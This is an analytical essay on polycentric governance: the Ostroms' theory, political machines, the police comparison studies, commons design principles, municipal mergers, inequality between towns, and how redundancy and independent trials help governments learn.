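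If an order counts as polycentric only when it produces efficiency and liberty, then polycentric orders perform well by definition, and no failure can count against them. McGinnis partly avoids this problem by using the term "proto-polycentric" for an order that has the structure and the process, whether or not it achieves the outcomes. He also thinks researchers should observe how well the centers coordinate, whereas some others have made effective coordination part of the definition. A test of whether many centers correct mistakes better than one should likewise identify the orders by structure and process, and measure their outcomes separately.

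McGinnis also doubts that "spontaneous" is the right word. A polycentric order has no central planner, but in his view it is "chock full of planners and schemers". The Los Angeles water district, for instance, existed because city officials and their lawyers had spent years drafting laws and making deals.

### Decentralization, federalism, markets and anarchy

Under *decentralization*, a central authority delegates power to local bodies and can take it back. If the center can lawfully dissolve a local body that keeps defying it, that body has only delegated power, however freely it uses that power. The Greater London Council looked like an independent center because it ran services across London and openly opposed the national government, but Parliament abolished it in 1986.

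*Federalism* gives regional governments powers that the national government cannot withdraw by itself. This supports a polycentric order, and Ostrom made it part of his design. But McGinnis points out that a federation can also consist of units neatly nested inside larger ones, up to a single national source of authority. He calls such a system fragmented but not fully polycentric, because it may produce little mutual adjustment. A polycentric order can also include bodies outside the federal hierarchy, such as a private arbitration panel.

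A *market* is one kind of polycentric order, in which firms and customers adjust to one another under property and contract law. But a polycentric system of government is not a market, because in Ostrom's account suppliers of public goods compete only after people have organized politically, as the residents of Lakewood did by forming a city.

*Anarchy*, in the sense of disorder, has no common rules that bind the centers. Ostrom thought that chaos would not last, so an arrangement that looks chaotic but persists must contain some order. This is probably right, but coercive arrangements such as protection rackets can also last a long time. Ostrom quoted Tocqueville, who wrote that authority "may be distributed in several ways, but it must always exist somewhere". A polycentric order has plenty of authority, spread among people who can hold one another to the rules.

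### A city with a boss

Ostrom's hard case is a city under a political boss. On paper, the city has a mayor, a council, a prosecutor and judges, each with their own powers. But campaigning in a large electorate is expensive. Ostrom drew on Moisei Ostrogorski, an early student of American party machines, who observed that in constituencies of more than 100,000 people, the advantage goes to someone who makes a business of assembling slates of candidates and running their campaigns.

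Such a person has to cover his costs, and he can if the officials he helped elect use their powers as he tells them to, perhaps by giving paving contracts to firms that pay him. A rival firm that unfairly loses a contract can complain to the prosecutor or sue, but the prosecutor and the judge also answer to the boss. The city's charter has not changed and its separate offices still exist, but the boss has in effect turned a polycentric system into a monocentric one.

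Ostrom concluded that a metropolis can have a polycentric government only as long as "no single set of decision makers" dominates all its decision-making structures. A water company can therefore have a monopoly on water, provided that the people it overcharges can turn to a court or legislature it does not control. A "set of decision makers" can be a party or a coalition as well as a single boss.

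Ostrom thought that American institutions made complete domination very unlikely. A bill needs one coalition to pass the House of Representatives, another to pass the Senate, and a very different one to overcome a president's veto. Party bosses had controlled several cities and states in the late nineteenth century, but in nearly 200 years no political machine had captured every center of decision nationwide, so reform had always been possible. He therefore opposed proposals to give America disciplined parties on the British model, which would have made it easier for one coalition to control everything.

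This record was little comfort to people in a city where the machine held every office they could turn to, and Ostrom admitted a good deal of corruption had occurred. His safeguards also assume part of what they are meant to secure. Honest elections and rivals who are free to run will restrain a boss, but a boss who controls the election officials can get rid of both. Reform then depends on an authority outside the city, such as a state court, that has both the power and a reason to step in.

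Ostrom also gave no measure of partial domination. A boss who controls the police and the courts but not the water board does not violate Ostrom's condition, though most residents would see little difference between his rule and total control. A better test would be whether, for each kind of harm the boss might do, the victims have somewhere to go that he does not control.

### Subsidiaries and rival states

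A parent company may own ten subsidiaries, each with its own board and contracts, and let them compete for customers. As long as it can replace their directors or close them down, its business is decentralized but not polycentric. Ostrom's extreme example of a directed order is a superior who commands one subordinate to destroy another, and a parent company can do something similar by having one subsidiary absorb another. The whole group may still be one center in a polycentric market. Companies that have different owners but depend on the same supplier or investor, as some AI developers do, are harder to classify.

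Rival states with no common law fail to form a polycentric order for a different reason. Nobody commands them and they constantly adjust to one another, but they lack a general system of rules that would make some of their moves unlawful and give others a reason to punish them. Without such rules, mutual adjustment can take the form of an arms race, in which each side builds weapons because the other has done so, and both can end up poorer and less safe. Hobbes used the way kings arm against each other to illustrate life without a sovereign.

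States have rules in some areas and not in others. They sign treaties, accept arbitration over trade and fishing, and retaliate against governments that break the terms. Ostrom's traders, who set up their own arbitration, show that rules can have force without an official enforcer over everybody. So relations among states may be polycentric in air traffic and close to anarchic in weapons. A good test is whether a powerful state suffers for breaking a rule.

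### Domination without a boss

Morrison, Adger and colleagues (2019), in *The black box of power in polycentric environmental governance*, complain that many studies of polycentric orders describe how the centers are arranged but not how unequal they are in power. They define power as the uneven capacity of different actors to influence the goals, process and outcomes of governance, and distinguish three kinds. *Power by design* is the formal authority to make rules, raise taxes and distribute money. *Pragmatic power* is the discretion of the people who apply the rules, who may bend them or only pretend to comply. *Framing power* is the ability to shape how people understand an issue and which questions they ask about it.

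The Great Barrier Reef is one of the cases Morrison and colleagues examine. The Australian government and the state of Queensland share responsibility for the reef, and its World Heritage listing gives UNESCO a role. In their account, officials sympathetic to industry used their discretion to avoid applying rules on threats to the reef. Industry groups, politicians and parts of the media also portrayed regulators, scientists and campaigners as obstacles to economic development, which made the public more willing to accept the repeal of laws on coastal development, land clearing and renewable energy.

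Local officials close to farming interests similarly weakened standards under the European Union's water law, which requires member states to make a plan for each river basin every six years. Farming groups presented the law as interference from Brussels, and local planning came to focus on water quality and play down access and supply.

REDD+ is a United Nations scheme that rewards developing countries for protecting their forests. Under it, governments, local elites and foreign "carbon entrepreneurs" got around safeguards for indigenous communities with insecure land rights. But local organizations used the scheme to win more secure land rights for indigenous groups. Morrison and colleagues criticize other researchers for looking only at the damage power does.

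Ostrom did consider power in his 1972 paper, which begins with the unequal power to enforce laws and goes on to political bosses. But bosses give orders, and in the reef and water cases, officials in different bodies may never have received any. They tended toward the same decisions because the same industries had won them over or had persuaded the public. Someone applying Ostrom's condition would find no single set of decision makers in command, even though the results might be much the same as if there were one. Morrison and colleagues add that having many institutions can hide this kind of manipulation, so two systems that look equally diverse on paper may differ greatly in how concentrated their decisions are.

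Their cases are short illustrations drawn from earlier studies, including some of their own, and none compares a polycentric structure with a single authority. An industry that can win over several agencies might have found it even easier to win over a single ministry. So the cases are good evidence that a polycentric structure does not prevent this kind of influence, but we cannot tell from them whether the structure makes such influence more likely.

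Tormos-Aponte and García-López make a related point in their study of the climate justice movement, which is itself polycentric. They want researchers to ask who participates in an arrangement, who is heard, who wins and who loses, none of which is shown by a diagram of overlapping jurisdictions.

### How such an order can decay

McGinnis criticizes the theory from within the Ostroms' school. He lists six ways real systems tend to fall short of the ideal: unequal structures, a bias toward small changes, great complexity, deep divisions, coordination failures, and a lack of clarity about values.

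Some of these troubles come from the features that are supposed to make the order work. Mutual adjustment relies on compromise, which favors small steps over large ones. It can help groups with different religions or cultures live together, but it rarely ends the divisions between them. Having many overlapping bodies gives people more places to take a complaint, but organizing to use them takes a lot of effort. Voters may also be unable to tell which official is responsible for a failure, so bad officials keep their jobs.

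Members of the school disagree about how polycentric orders tend to develop. McGinnis quotes Paul Dragos Aligica, who believes that polycentricity spreads from markets to courts and then to politics. McGinnis accepts that such orders keep producing new institutions, but adds that people abandon and forget some institutions and that powerful actors suppress others. Neither gives much reason to think that growth will always outpace these losses.

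In a video for the Ostrom Workshop, *PG sustainability and distributed stewardship*, McGinnis argues that researchers have relied too much on order emerging by itself. He wants them to study how participants' actions strengthen or undermine the system over time, and he says the school has neglected the participants' shared responsibility for looking after it. Vincent Ostrom had at least one such responsibility in mind when he wrote about citizens who risk punishment to challenge an unconstitutional law.

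*Empirical research on polycentric governance* (Baldwin et al., 2023) proposes a framework for studying these changes, covering the context in which the centers work, how they operate, what outcomes they produce, and how those outcomes feed back into the system. Suppose a mining company profits because one agency grants permits too easily. It spends some of the profit lobbying the legislature, which narrows the powers of a stricter agency. The company then makes more money and lobbies again. Every step may be lawful, and the number of agencies stays the same, but after a few rounds the stricter agency no longer makes any important decisions.

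The Ostrom school replies that giving one body a monopoly would be worse. Ostrom conceded that public agencies can collude to raid the treasury and that competition between them can do harm. But he thought victims would have fewer remedies under a monopoly than in a polycentric system, where they can take their grievances to other officials. McGinnis similarly argues that even an imperfect polycentric system gives people continued access to several ways of improving it. His principle is that any group with a common problem should have easy access to several means of dealing with it, and so should any group that might be harmed by the response.

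This is a reasonable answer to someone who wants to hand everything to a single authority, because whoever captures that authority captures everything. It is less helpful to people who lack the money or organization to use their formal access. McGinnis also writes that a "truly polycentric" system would give oppressed people adequate means of escape, but this is partly a matter of definition, and people in an actual system can't tell from it whether they have such means. Whether they do depends on how hard it is to get a hearing in another venue after they lose, and on whether the people who beat them also control that venue.

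## Whether overlapping jurisdictions serve people better than one

People mostly want ordinary services from local government, such as police who come when called, tap water and roads without holes. Metropolitan reformers expected one large government to provide these better and more cheaply, whereas Ostrom, Tiebout and Warren (1961) thought no single boundary could suit all these services. In the 1970s, Elinor Ostrom and her colleagues tested the reformers' belief by studying police departments and found little support for it. Later studies of whole regions and merged towns have given less clear support to either side.

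### Why no single boundary fits

A playground matters to the people who live near it, while national defense protects a whole country. Ostrom, Tiebout and Warren concluded that every public good has its own public, made up of the people it affects. They proposed four criteria for deciding where to draw a government's boundaries.

*Control* requires a government's boundaries to include whatever it is trying to manage. No single city could control southern California's smog, so county air pollution districts took on the job. But even the counties were too small, and the state took over more and more of the work.

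*Efficiency* requires a unit large enough to produce the service cheaply. A machine for painting center stripes would often sit idle in one small town, but several towns can share it and keep it busy.

*Political representation* means that the people a decision affects should have a say in it, and preferably nobody else. A city of three million is poorly suited to planning a playground that almost none of its voters will ever see.

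*Local self-determination* leaves the choice to residents. Forming a city in the United States usually took a petition and a local vote. The three writers observed that American practice generally put self-determination above the other three criteria.

The criteria of efficiency and representation can conflict badly, as one of the paper's own examples shows. The paper praises Los Angeles for managing the Owens River together with its own river, which gave the city more water, power and recreation than managing the two separately would have. But the Owens Valley lies far to the north, and its farmers, who had no vote in Los Angeles, lost much of the water they had relied on.

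A region also needs far more public goods than it could have governments, and the group of people each good serves keeps changing, so government boundaries will never match those groups perfectly. Governments can redraw their boundaries, cooperate across them, or pass a problem up to a higher level. A single metropolitan government is a good size for providing harbors, airports and imported water, but it is too large for some local needs. Residents may wait two or three years for it to lay a sidewalk, even if they are paying for the sidewalk themselves.

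Vincent Ostrom later stated three conditions that a polycentric system must meet to perform efficiently. The size of its governments must match the scale of the effects of different public goods, the governments must cooperate where joint work benefits them all, and they must have another way to settle their conflicts. He did not claim that every polycentric system meets these conditions. That limit is sensible, but it lets his supporters excuse any region with many governments that performs badly by saying it failed one of the conditions. To test the theory fairly, researchers have to check whether a region meets the conditions before they look at its results.

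### Small buyers and large suppliers

Small towns can partly overcome the problem of scale by buying services, as Lakewood did from Los Angeles County. The chief administrators of cities under the Lakewood Plan came to look for more suppliers so that they could bargain harder with each. Ostrom, Tiebout and Warren reported that this pressure led the county to reorganize its policing, fire protection, libraries and street repairs.

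Competition among suppliers works only if the buyer can tell what it is getting. For a fire department, the three writers suggested subtracting a town's actual fire losses from the losses it could expect with no fire protection. They had no comparable measure for police. Arrests may rise because officers are working better or because there is more crime. Where a town cannot judge the results, suppliers may compete by offering favors to the officials who negotiate the contract.

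Contracts have other drawbacks. A supplier's employees answer to the supplier, so a town council may learn less about its streets from them than it would from its own staff. A county could also use money meant for welfare to lower its prices for services where it faces competition. In Los Angeles, a grand jury examined the county's accounts to prevent this, so even a market among governments needed outside oversight.

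### The police studies

Parks (1976), in *Police Patrol in Metropolitan Areas*, describes how critics had long blamed the poor performance of American police on fragmentation and called for massive restructuring. Elinor Ostrom and her colleagues, including Parks, tested this claim by comparing pairs of similar neighborhoods, one with its own small police force and the other served by a big-city department. If the residents are alike, a difference in service is more likely to come from the department.

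They first compared three Indianapolis suburbs that had their own police departments (Beech Grove, Lawrence and Speedway) with nearby neighborhoods inside the city's police district. Samir IsHak ran a similar study around Grand Rapids, Michigan. The neighborhoods were white and middle-class. The small departments served fewer than 20,000 people each, and the large ones between 200,000 and 450,000. Elinor Ostrom and Whitaker reported in *Community Control and Governmental Responsiveness* (1974) that the small departments provided more service at similar or lower cost.

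Comfortable suburbs can afford good police, so critics of small jurisdictions could reply that a poor community would do worse on its own. Ostrom and Whitaker therefore studied Phoenix and East Chicago Heights, two Black villages that always ranked among the bottom five municipalities around Chicago in income and social standing. Each had a few thousand residents and a police budget of about $40,000 a year. Part-time officers earned $1.60 an hour. One lieutenant usually drove his own car on duty, with a radio he had bought himself.

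They compared the villages with three similar Black neighborhoods in Chicago, whose police department employed over 12,500 people and was one of the best trained and best financed in the country. They estimated that the department spent more than $500,000 a year on each neighborhood, about fourteen times the budget of either village. They then asked residents about their dealings with the police and what they thought of the police.

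| Share of respondents who | Two villages | Three Chicago neighborhoods |
|---|---|---|
| had not been victims of crime in the past year | 75% | 74% |
| did not stay at home for fear of crime | 58% | 45% |
| said the police arrived within five minutes | 60% | 48% |
| said the police gave effective help | 95% | 94% |
| believed the police treat everyone equally | 46% | 18% |
| believed the police look out for the average citizen | 56% | 36% |
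| believed the police do not take bribes | 37% | 21% |

Some of these differences are weak evidence. The figures for arrival times come from only 30 villagers and 44 Chicagoans. The cost comparison understates what policing the villages cost, because the county sheriff did their detective and laboratory work and this does not appear in their budgets. Villagers may also have been more lenient in rating officers they knew. But 37 percent of the village respondents lived in public housing and none of the Chicago respondents did, which the researchers expected to lower the villages' ratings. The safest conclusion is that Chicago spent far more without giving these residents service they considered better.

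In St. Louis the researchers could compare a wider range of departments. Parks's *Victims' Satisfaction with the Police* describes a sample of 44 neighborhoods, matched on home ownership, age and wealth and grouped by the size and type of their police agency. Across Indianapolis, Chicago, St. Louis, Grand Rapids and Nashville, the researchers found no large, centralized department that outperformed smaller ones in similar neighborhoods across their range of measures. The results are impressively consistent, but most of the studies came from one group of scholars and relied heavily on residents' reports. People who live in an independent suburb may also differ from city residents in ways that matching on age and wealth does not remove.

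### Patrol cars and laboratories

To study how police worked together across a whole region, which the matched neighborhoods could not show, Elinor Ostrom, Parks and Whitaker (1977) surveyed 80 small and medium-sized metropolitan areas in *Policing Metropolitan America*. They counted 1,454 agencies that patrolled, directed traffic or investigated crimes. One area had two such agencies and another had 91.

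They found little of the duplication that reformers expected. Where two agencies patrolled the same area, they usually divided the work by time of day, type of road or type of client. Agencies that investigated crimes in the same place usually coordinated. About nine in ten patrol agencies gave or received emergency help across their boundaries. This is direct evidence that governments can meet Vincent Ostrom's condition about cooperation without merging.

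Small departments also put more of their officers on the street. At 10 p.m., the typical municipal department with 5 to 10 officers had one officer on patrol for fewer than 2,400 residents, while the typical department with more than 150 officers had one for more than 4,200. Large departments were likely to have a larger share of their staff in administration. But Elinor Ostrom and her colleagues warned that this did not show small departments protected people better, because nobody had yet established what the extra patrols achieved.

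Other police work suited larger units. A chemist who analyzes evidence needs expensive equipment, and a force of ten officers would seldom use it. Most departments sent evidence to an outside laboratory and recruits to an outside academy. The same researchers' longer report, *Patterns of Metropolitan Policing* (1978), adds that most areas had a single jail for people awaiting trial, shared by all the local agencies. It also reports that very few small agencies investigated murders and that they usually left them to the county.

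Parks and Elinor Ostrom later reanalyzed these data to see which metropolitan areas got the most police output for their resources. Areas with many separate patrol forces did better, and so did areas with only a few suppliers of radio communications and laboratory work. A small department did well partly because it could call on a sheriff, a state laboratory and its neighbors, and it might have done badly alone, so the police research does not support small government as such.

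### Groundwater and the design principles

*Community Policing on American Indian Reservations* (2022) points out that the early police studies did not set out any principles of self-government, such as how a group should write and enforce its own rules. Elinor Ostrom found such principles by studying common-pool resources, which she had begun in the 1960s with a dissertation on groundwater.

Her case was West Basin, a groundwater basin under the coast near Los Angeles. By the 1940s, cities, water companies and industrial firms were pumping out water far faster than it was naturally replaced, and seawater was seeping in. Each had little reason to stop, because its neighbors would pump whatever water it left.

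The pumpers formed an association, where they met regularly and shared information, and some of them sued the others so that a court would set everyone's share. A state agency told the court that matching the natural supply would require cutting pumping by about two-thirds. The pumpers negotiated a smaller cut, which the court approved in 1961, and used imported water to make up some of the difference. They also got the legislature to allow a new district that could charge pumpers and spend the money on refilling the basin. The county injected fresh water along the coast to keep seawater out.

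The basin never came under a single authority, and the arrangement lasted. But the pumpers relied on a state court to bind those who would not join, and on state engineers for figures everyone could accept. They could also buy water from elsewhere. Pumpers along the Mojave River, a desert stream in the same part of the state, tried to reach a similar settlement but gave up in the 1970s.

In *Governing the Commons* (1990), Elinor Ostrom compared cases like these from around the world, including Swiss mountain pastures, Japanese village forests and Spanish irrigation canals. Some had lasted for centuries, and others had failed. She found that the rules themselves varied enormously but that the lasting systems shared eight features, which she called design principles:

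1. Everyone knows who may use the resource and where it begins and ends.
2. The rules fit local conditions, and what people take is in proportion to what they contribute.
3. Most of the people who live under the rules can take part in changing them.
4. Monitors watch the resource and its users, and they are users themselves or answer to them.
5. Penalties start small and grow with the seriousness of the offense.
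6. Users can settle disputes quickly and cheaply.
7. Higher authorities respect the users' right to make their own rules.
8. If the resource is part of a larger system, organizations at several levels share the work of governing it.

In *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management* (2010), Cox, Arnold and Villamayor-Tomás analyzed 91 studies and found the principles well supported, but recommended splitting three of them. One of the three combined knowing who the users are with knowing where the resource ends. These need to be separate because a fishing village may know exactly who belongs to it even though the fish swim in and out of its waters.

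A later review, *Explaining success and failure in the commons* (Baggio et al., 2016), looked at how the principles combined in 69 cases of irrigation, fishing and forestry. Clear limits on who could take part mattered more for mobile resources such as fish, and monitoring mattered more for stationary ones. The second principle was important almost everywhere.

Both reviews depend on the cases researchers chose to write up. They also cannot easily separate causes from effects, since a group that already gets along may find it easier to appoint monitors and agree on penalties. McGinnis (2014), in *Reflections on Fifty Papers from the Ostrom Workshop*, rejects the "small is beautiful" reading of this research. He accepts that some communities ruin their resources, and would let governments step in when users fail to manage a resource or violate basic standards of fairness.

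The reviews have a more serious limitation as evidence for polycentric governance because only the last two of the eight principles concern a group's relations with other centers. The first six describe how a single group should run its own affairs, so a village could follow them perfectly while draining the river the next village depends on. Strong support for the principles as a set is therefore good evidence that local groups can govern themselves, but much weaker evidence that many such groups together make a good system.

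### Kentucky, Denmark and other mergers

The police researchers had compared neighborhoods. *The Politics of Dissatisfaction* (Lyons, Lowery and DeHoog, 1992) compared two whole systems of local government in Kentucky by surveying residents of matched neighborhoods in each. Lexington had merged with its surrounding county in 1974, while Louisville had not yet merged with its county, which contained dozens of small cities. If small governments keep people informed and satisfied, residents of the Louisville area should have scored higher on both.

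People in the small cities were no more satisfied with their services than people in Lexington, and no more involved in local affairs. They also knew less about which services their own local government provided, and often credited or blamed it for another government's work. This confusion weakens the case for having many governments, because residents who do not know who runs a service cannot hold the right officials to account or compare them with others.

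Defenders of small governments could object that many of the small cities around Louisville provided few services, so residents had little to be satisfied with, and that two metropolitan areas are a very small sample. Both objections are fair, but it would be inconsistent to dismiss these surveys while accepting the surveys of residents that favored small police forces.

Mergers offer another test, because researchers can observe the same places before and after. But towns usually choose whether to merge, and the ones that do may already be in trouble. Denmark's national reform of 2007 largely avoided this problem by requiring most small municipalities to merge. It cut the number of municipalities from 271 to 98 and left 32 unchanged.

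*Jurisdiction Size and Local Government Policy Expenditure* (Blom-Hansen, Houlberg and colleagues, 2016) compared how spending changed in the two groups. Overall, the mergers saved nothing. Costs fell in some policy areas and rose in others, and for most services size made no difference. Ostrom, Tiebout and Warren would have expected something like this, since a new boundary that suits one service better will suit another worse. But the result also doesn't support the view that larger governments are generally more wasteful.

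Results elsewhere vary. In Israel, Reingewertz (2012) found that mergers cut municipal spending by about 9 percent with no sign of worse services. In the Netherlands, Allers and Geertsema (2016) found that mergers had no clear effect on total spending or service levels. The Israeli result shows that some municipalities are too small and that forcing them to merge can save money.

Mergers also affect who has influence. Lassen and Serritzlew (2011), in *Jurisdiction Size and Local Democracy*, found that the Danish reform made residents less confident that they could understand and take part in local politics. Harjunen, Saarimaa and Tukiainen (2021) found that after mergers in Finland, places with few seats on the merged council lost more public jobs. This supports the concern about representation in the 1961 paper, since a merged government still has to decide where to put its offices and tends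 to favor the places with the most votes on the council.

### Rich towns and poor towns

All these comparisons can miss inequality between towns, which is probably the worst fault of having many local governments. If each town pays for its own services, a rich town can have better schools than a poor one at a lower tax rate. Wealthy people then have a reason to form their own towns and use zoning rules to keep poorer people out.

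In *Cities by Contract* (1981), the political scientist Gary Miller argued that homeowners and businesses formed many of the new cities around Los Angeles to keep their property taxes low and avoid paying for services to poorer people. In his account, Lakewood's arrangement of buying services cheaply from the county, which Ostrom, Tiebout and Warren admired for its efficiency, made this easier.

Poor towns need revenue, and some raise it through fines. One of the two villages near Chicago had long been known as a speed trap, and until shortly before the study, traffic fines had paid for most of its police. In 2015 the United States Department of Justice reported that Ferguson, one of about ninety municipalities in St. Louis County, had used its police and court to raise revenue, and that the burden fell mostly on Black residents. Having its own small police department did not make Ferguson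 responsive to the people it was fining.

Ostrom and Whitaker took the objection seriously, but they doubted that large cities redistribute much money to the poor. They also argued that more money does not help if officials spend it on the wrong things. In one poor neighborhood of Columbus, Ohio, doctors had proposed fancy new clinics, but the residents wanted a doctor who worked at night. Finally, they pointed out that a state can collect taxes from everyone and give the money to small governments.

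The doubt about redistribution fits poorly with their own figures. They thought Chicago probably spent more on policing its poor Black neighborhoods than it collected from them for policing, and it spent fourteen times as much as the villages could. Their point about how the money is spent is stronger, because this spending did not make residents think better of the police.

State aid is the most promising answer in principle, but it depends on politicians whose voters live in richer towns. Illinois returned a small share of its income tax to municipalities, and both village mayors said this helped. But the villages were too small and too poor to qualify for most grants. The only federal police grant open to them would have paid for studies on merging their police forces with their neighbors'.

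Putting everyone under one government does not guarantee equal treatment either. Ostrom and Whitaker reported a 1966 national survey that asked people to rate their police. Among those with incomes of $10,000 or more, 55 percent of white residents of central cities gave the police the highest rating for promptness, compared with 8 percent of Black residents of central cities. White residents of independent suburbs gave that rating most often, at 73 percent. Income cannot easily explain the gap within central cities, where many Black and white residents shared a police department. Dissatisfied white residents could move to a suburb, but housing discrimination denied most Black residents this choice.

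A large government can therefore neglect its poor neighborhoods, and a collection of small ones can leave poor towns without outside help. But only the large government already has the power to move money from rich areas to poor ones. Small governments need a higher authority to do it. The three conditions for efficiency do not require such transfers, so a region could satisfy all of them while its poorest towns remained unable to pay for decent services.

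### Good service and learning

The evidence on service quality is strongest against the reformers' assumption that one large government generally does better. Small police forces matched or beat large ones at patrol, and the Danish mergers saved no money overall. There is weaker evidence that many governments generally do better. The evidence is good for patrol, where officers benefit from knowing the area, but the Kentucky findings count against a general claim, and none of the studies shows that small units would do well without support from larger ones.

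Good service also does not show that governments learn from one another. Officers in a small village may serve it well because they know the residents, even if they have never studied another department. Ostrom and Whitaker compared the villages with Chicago, but they do not indicate that the Chicago police made the same comparison or changed anything because of it. Some experience did move between departments, because the villages trained officers and the best of them soon left for neighboring forces that paid more. This may have helped the neighbors, but the villages had to start again with new recruits.

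## How many jurisdictions can learn more than one

For the Chicago police to learn from the two villages, somebody would have had to notice that the villages did things differently, measure how well it worked, and compare the results with Chicago's. The department would then have had to adopt the change and keep it after the people who had pushed for it retired. Having many governments makes it more likely that one of them tries something different, but any of the later steps can still fail. Supporters of polycentric governance often call the whole process "experimentation", as though having many governments were enough to produce it.

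### Five steps from a trial to a lesson

Suppose that fifty states all want fewer road deaths. *Variation* means that they try different things, such as speed cameras in one state and stricter driving tests in another. If they all hire the same consultant, they may all try the same thing. *Measurement* means finding out what happened, which is hard where deaths rise and fall by chance from year to year. *Comparison* means working out whether the cameras or something else, such as a new bypass, caused the change. *Adoption* means that other states take up the better policy. *Retention* means that they keep it for as long as it works, and remember why they dropped policies that failed. If each step went well seven times in ten, independently of the others, about one trial in six would leave a lasting improvement.

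Governments can also adopt a policy without comparing results. In 1931 California passed a fair trade law, and ten other states copied it word for word, including two serious typographical errors. Strumpf (2002), in *Does Government Decentralization Increase Policy Innovation*, uses this case to show that states copy one another, but it gives little reason to think they had studied the law's results. Political scientists call the spread of a policy from one government to others *policy diffusion*, and learning is only one of its causes.

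Elinor Ostrom argued in *Understanding Institutional Diversity* (2005) that nobody can work out the best rules in advance, because there are too many possible combinations. She sorted rules into seven kinds, including rules about who may take part, what they may do and what they gain or lose. If a fishery had only ten options of each kind, it could choose among ten million combinations. The effect of one rule also depends on the others. For example, a catch limit does little without inspectors. She therefore thought we should treat every policy change as an experiment that might fail.

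This is a good argument for trying things, but not yet for having many governments. Blind trial can also achieve little, since fifty fisheries that each tried a new combination every year would need 200,000 years to try all ten million. They need some theory of what is likely to work, and their trials should help them improve it.

In 1972, Vincent Ostrom proposed treating reforms as political experiments. Ostrom and the reformers of the time agreed that the big American cities were in trouble, but they disagreed about why. The reformers thought wealthy people had escaped to the suburbs and taken their taxes with them, so they wanted one government for each region. Ostrom thought poor people had no voice in a city of a million, so he wanted neighborhoods to govern themselves. These diagnoses lead to different predictions. If a region merged its governments, researchers could compare it with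 regions that had not and see whose predictions were more accurate.

He warned that this chance would be lost if analysts treated reform as a war of slogans. But it is easy to be less open-minded about one's own side. He himself assumed from casual observation that there was an "obvious" answer to whether services vary widely between neighborhoods of the same large city. Officials have a stronger reason to avoid an honest test. The psychologist Donald Campbell, whose article *Reforms as Experiments* (1969) Ostrom cited, observed that an official who has promised that a reform will work cannot risk finding out that it doesn't.

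### Laboratories and backups

The most famous defense of letting separate governments experiment comes from a dispute about ice. In 1925 Oklahoma banned making ice for sale without a license and let officials refuse a license where existing plants already met the need. The New State Ice Company, which had invested $500,000 in Oklahoma City, sued Liebmann for starting to build a rival plant without a license. The Supreme Court decided for Liebmann in 1932. The majority opinion, reproduced in LSU Law's *Brandeis dissent on the states as laboratories*, held that the law fostered monopoly and that calling it experimental did not make it constitutional.

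Justice Louis Brandeis dissented. In the sentence that made the case famous, quoted in the Center for the Study of Federalism's *New State Ice Company v. Liebmann (1932)*, he wrote that a state could "serve as a laboratory" and try new policies "without risk to the rest of the country". As far as he could tell, no state had treated ice this way before, so the law was an experiment. But the law also stopped Liebmann from trying something himself. Brandeis wanted many states to test different laws, yet he accepted that needless duplication of plants could lead to high prices and poor service.

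The political scientist Martin Landau defended duplication in *Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap* (1969). He began with a flight that had a rudder problem. The pilot landed safely by using other features of the aircraft to compensate. Landau thought that administrators who removed every duplicate from a government would also remove what makes it reliable.

Landau wrote that arithmetic increases in redundancy bring geometric increases in reliability (quoted in Acquisition Talk's *Can defense acquisition become highly reliable*, 2022). If a part and its backups each fail one time in ten, independently of one another, then two will both fail one time in a hundred, and three will all fail one time in a thousand. Duplicates also reveal mistakes. Landau wrote that in an organization with the minimum number of parts "error could not be detected" (quoted in Acquisition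 Talk's *DoD’s attempt at rational calculus may be the height of folly*, 2021). Someone with one thermometer cannot tell that it is wrong, but if two disagree, at least one must be wrong, and a third allows a good guess about which.

This depends on the parts failing independently. *Common Cause Failures Dominate and Defeat Redundancy*, a NASA paper, explains that however many backups there are, total failure is at least as likely as a single event that disables them all. With a 2 percent chance of such an event, the three parts in the example fail together about 2.1 percent of the time instead of 0.1 percent, and adding seven more would hardly help. Downer (2009), in *When failure is an option*, similarly argues that regulators' reasoning about redundancy predicts its practical effects imperfectly.

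Learning also requires variety, which redundancy does not. Blanken and Lepore, in *Unpacking the various meanings of redundancy*, distinguish several arrangements that people call redundant, including "true redundancy" and "portfolio diversification". Ten identical pumps will keep the water flowing when one breaks down, but only pumps of different designs can show which design is best. If a region's fire departments all work the same way, they may cover for one another very well, but the region may learn almost nothing from having several.

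### The best of fifty

Suppose the results of possible policies follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with standard deviation *s*, so about two-thirds of them fall within *s* of the average. An authority that picks one policy without knowing how good it is can expect an average result. If several governments try different policies and can identify the best, they can expect to find a better one. On average, the best of three independent trials is about 0.85*s* above the average policy, the best of ten 1.54*s*, and the best of fifty 2.25*s*.

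For example, suppose the average road policy prevents 10 deaths a year in each state and *s* is 4 deaths. The best of three policies would then prevent about 13 deaths, the best of ten about 16, and the best of fifty about 19. If every state switched to the best of the fifty, they would save nearly twice as many lives. The first ten trials account for more than two-thirds of this gain.

But the trials may not be independent. States that read the same reports, hire the same advisers or follow the same fashion will tend to succeed and fail together. If the correlation between any two results is *r*, each result has a shared part and a part of its own. The shared part raises or lowers every state's result equally, so picking the best gains nothing from it. The parts that differ have a spread of only *s*√(1 − *r*), so the gain is multiplied by √(1 − *r*). At *r* = 0.75 the gain is halved, and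 fifty trials gain about 1.12*s*, slightly less than five independent ones. The legal scholar Henry Hart, whom Wiseman and Owen quote, praised American federalism in 1954 for its "forty-eight separate centers" of experimentation. But the number of centers is weak evidence of how independent they are, as it is for Denmark's research funders and for AI models that make the same mistakes.

Measurement error is a further problem, because the state with the best figures may only have been lucky. Let *v* be the spread of the real differences between the trials, *m* the spread of the measurement errors, and *e* the multiple for the number of trials (2.25 for fifty). The policy with the best measured result then beats the average by a true margin of *e* × *v*²/√(*v*² + *m*²). The table shows the results when *m* equals *s*.

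| Number of trials | Independent, measured exactly | Independent, measured with error | Correlated at 0.75, measured exactly | Correlated at 0.75, measured with error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.85*s* | 0.60*s* | 0.42*s* | 0.19*s* |
| 5 | 1.16*s* | 0.82*s* | 0.58*s* | 0.26*s* |
| 10 | 1.54*s* | 1.09*s* | 0.77*s* | 0.34*s* |
| 50 | 2.25*s* | 1.59*s* | 1.12*s* | 0.50*s* |

Ten independent trials with exact measurement are nearly as useful as fifty with large errors, so a region may gain more from better statistics than from more governments. Errors also make the policy that scores best look better than it is. With fifty independent trials, it appears to beat the average by about 3.2*s* but really beats it by 1.6*s*. States that copy it will be disappointed, and some may drop it even though it was an improvement.

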